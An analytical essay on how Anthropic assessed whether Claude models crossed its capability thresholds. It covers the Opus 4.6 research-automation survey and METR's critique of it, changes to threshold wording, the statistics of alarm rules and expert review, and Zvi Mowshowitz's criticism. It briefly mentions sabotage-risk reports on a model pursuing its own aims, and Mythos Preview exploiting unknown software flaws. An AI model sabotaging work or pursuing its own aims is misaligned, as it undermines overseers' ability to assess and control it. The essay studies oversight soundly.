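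Nine months later, Anthropic handled AI research differently. Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the cutoffs the company used to rule out the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical analysis of the model's system card, highlights a task on which one experimental set-up achieved a 427-fold speed-up. The cutoff was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. Under its approach to Opus 4, the company would have treated the threshold as crossed.

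Anthropic concluded instead that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, mainly because of general impressions of its work on long tasks and a survey of 16 staff. The decision had limited practical effect. The policy required a model above the threshold to have a certain level of security, which Opus 4.6 already had. It also required a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own aims, and Anthropic prepared a report on sabotage risks to meet this requirement.

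The biology results for Opus 4.6 were also mixed. The model did better than its predecessor on automated tests but was slightly less helpful to people in an expert trial, and it still made critical errors. Anthropic judged that the model was below the next threshold for weapons but admitted that this was less clear than it would have liked.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy kept capability thresholds but put less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out tests. Anthropic must now give an overall assessment of risk, including how well its safeguards work. If the safeguards are already strong enough, it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold. This fits an alarm's purpose of prompting a response, but it makes the assessment depend more on whether the safeguards really are strong enough.

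Developers also have to use judgment in interpreting the wording of a threshold. In early 2026, CB-2 covered models that could "significantly help" certain attackers to make new weapons. In its April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading this model and many others already qualified, because they make people more productive in general. It rejected that reading as contrary to the policy's purpose and said it would probably revise the text. It did so in May, and the new definition is about replacing scarce experts.

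The revision may well describe the danger better. A threshold that almost every model crosses is as useless as a saturated test. But when a developer changes the wording after a model has arguably crossed the threshold, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the developer corrected the threshold or relaxed it.

### Sixteen staff as sixteen indicators

Each employee's answer in the survey about Opus 4.6 can be treated as one indicator's reading. According to Anthropic's card, none of the 16 participants thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job with the tools available then or soon afterwards.

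METR, which saw the questions and summaries of the follow-up, found that five of the 16 respondents didn't initially choose the lowest option, "unlikely within 3 months". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it.

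An any-one rule would have triggered an alarm on the first answers, but a majority vote wouldn't have. The follow-up worked like the second stage of a screen, rechecking only the worrying answers. The 11 people who had given the reassuring answer could have misunderstood the threshold too, but nobody asked them to reconsider. METR also thought employees might feel more pressure in conversation to give a reassuring answer, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

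A more serious problem was that the lowest option covered every probability below 50%. If all 16 employees had believed there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher, the survey would have produced the same unanimous result. By the rule described earlier, a 40% chance is too high to ignore if a missed warning is at least twice as bad as a false alarm. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write in a percentage.

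The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title named the safety level in question, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities that Anthropic didn't expect to see. All 16 people saw that heading, so any bias it caused would be a shared error that a larger sample couldn't remove. METR also doubts that people can judge how AI affects their own work, because software developers in its earlier trials did so poorly.

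METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied heavily on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Without that evidence, it would probably have disagreed. But developers don't yet have evidence from public use when they decide whether to release a model.

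### The case for judgment

A person can recognise that a test is broken, as Anthropic did with the DNA-screening grader, whereas a fixed rule still counts the result. Experts can also give more weight to a long trial than to a quick quiz. The best rule for combining indicators also weights them unequally, but it needs error rates that developers don't have, so an expert's estimate of the weights may be better than treating every test equally.

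Developers can also use their judgment to raise an alarm where no rule exists. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber attacks when it released Opus 4.6. Two months later, after Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, Anthropic gave the model to only a small number of partners and stated that its policy hadn't required this restriction.

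Parts of Anthropic's process are designed to keep these judgments honest. For Opus 4.6, the teams that ran the tests wrote a report, a separate team criticised it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the decision. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its mission, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. METR's review was a useful test of the assessment, though Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

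We can think of expert judgment as a confirming test with unknown error rates. The any-one alarm from the earlier example detects 71% of narrow dangers, and at a 1% base rate, one in eight of its alarms is correct. If experts reviewed every alarm and dismissed 90% of the false ones but also 20% of the true ones, 53% of the remaining alarms would be correct, and the detection rate would fall to 57%. That would be a large improvement for many purposes.

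If the experts dismissed half of all alarms, true or false, the detection rate would fall to about 35% and still only one in eight of the remaining alarms would be true. Their review therefore helps only if they dismiss false alarms more often than true ones. Developers have had too few confirmed dangers to check whether they do.

### What outside critics want

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, usually agrees with Anthropic's decisions but not with how it reaches them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he accepted the safety level chosen for that model but wrote that the system for choosing it "has broken down", and added that other developers' systems are worse. In the second part of the review, he doubted that the process would reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

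The criticism continued after Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next models in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, called the threshold decisions "a function of vibes". In one biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but wanted to know what higher score would have crossed the threshold.

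This seems a reasonable request even for a company that relies on judgment. Anthropic could state before testing that, for example, a feasibility score of 6 would count as crossing the threshold unless it published a reason to disregard the result. Experts could still overrule a faulty test, but only openly, and they could still raise an alarm when every score was low. Committing in advance would make it harder for a company to accept a series of small increases, none of which looks decisive, until a model is well past the level that would once have worried it.

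People can still dispute whether a numerical threshold has been crossed. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. A rule based on the central estimate would not trigger at 1.9, but a rule that triggers unless the company can rule out a doubling would. The estimate and the threshold may also measure different things, because Anthropic clarified in its policy in April 2026 that "progress" refers to the growth of AI capabilities rather than the productivity of researchers.
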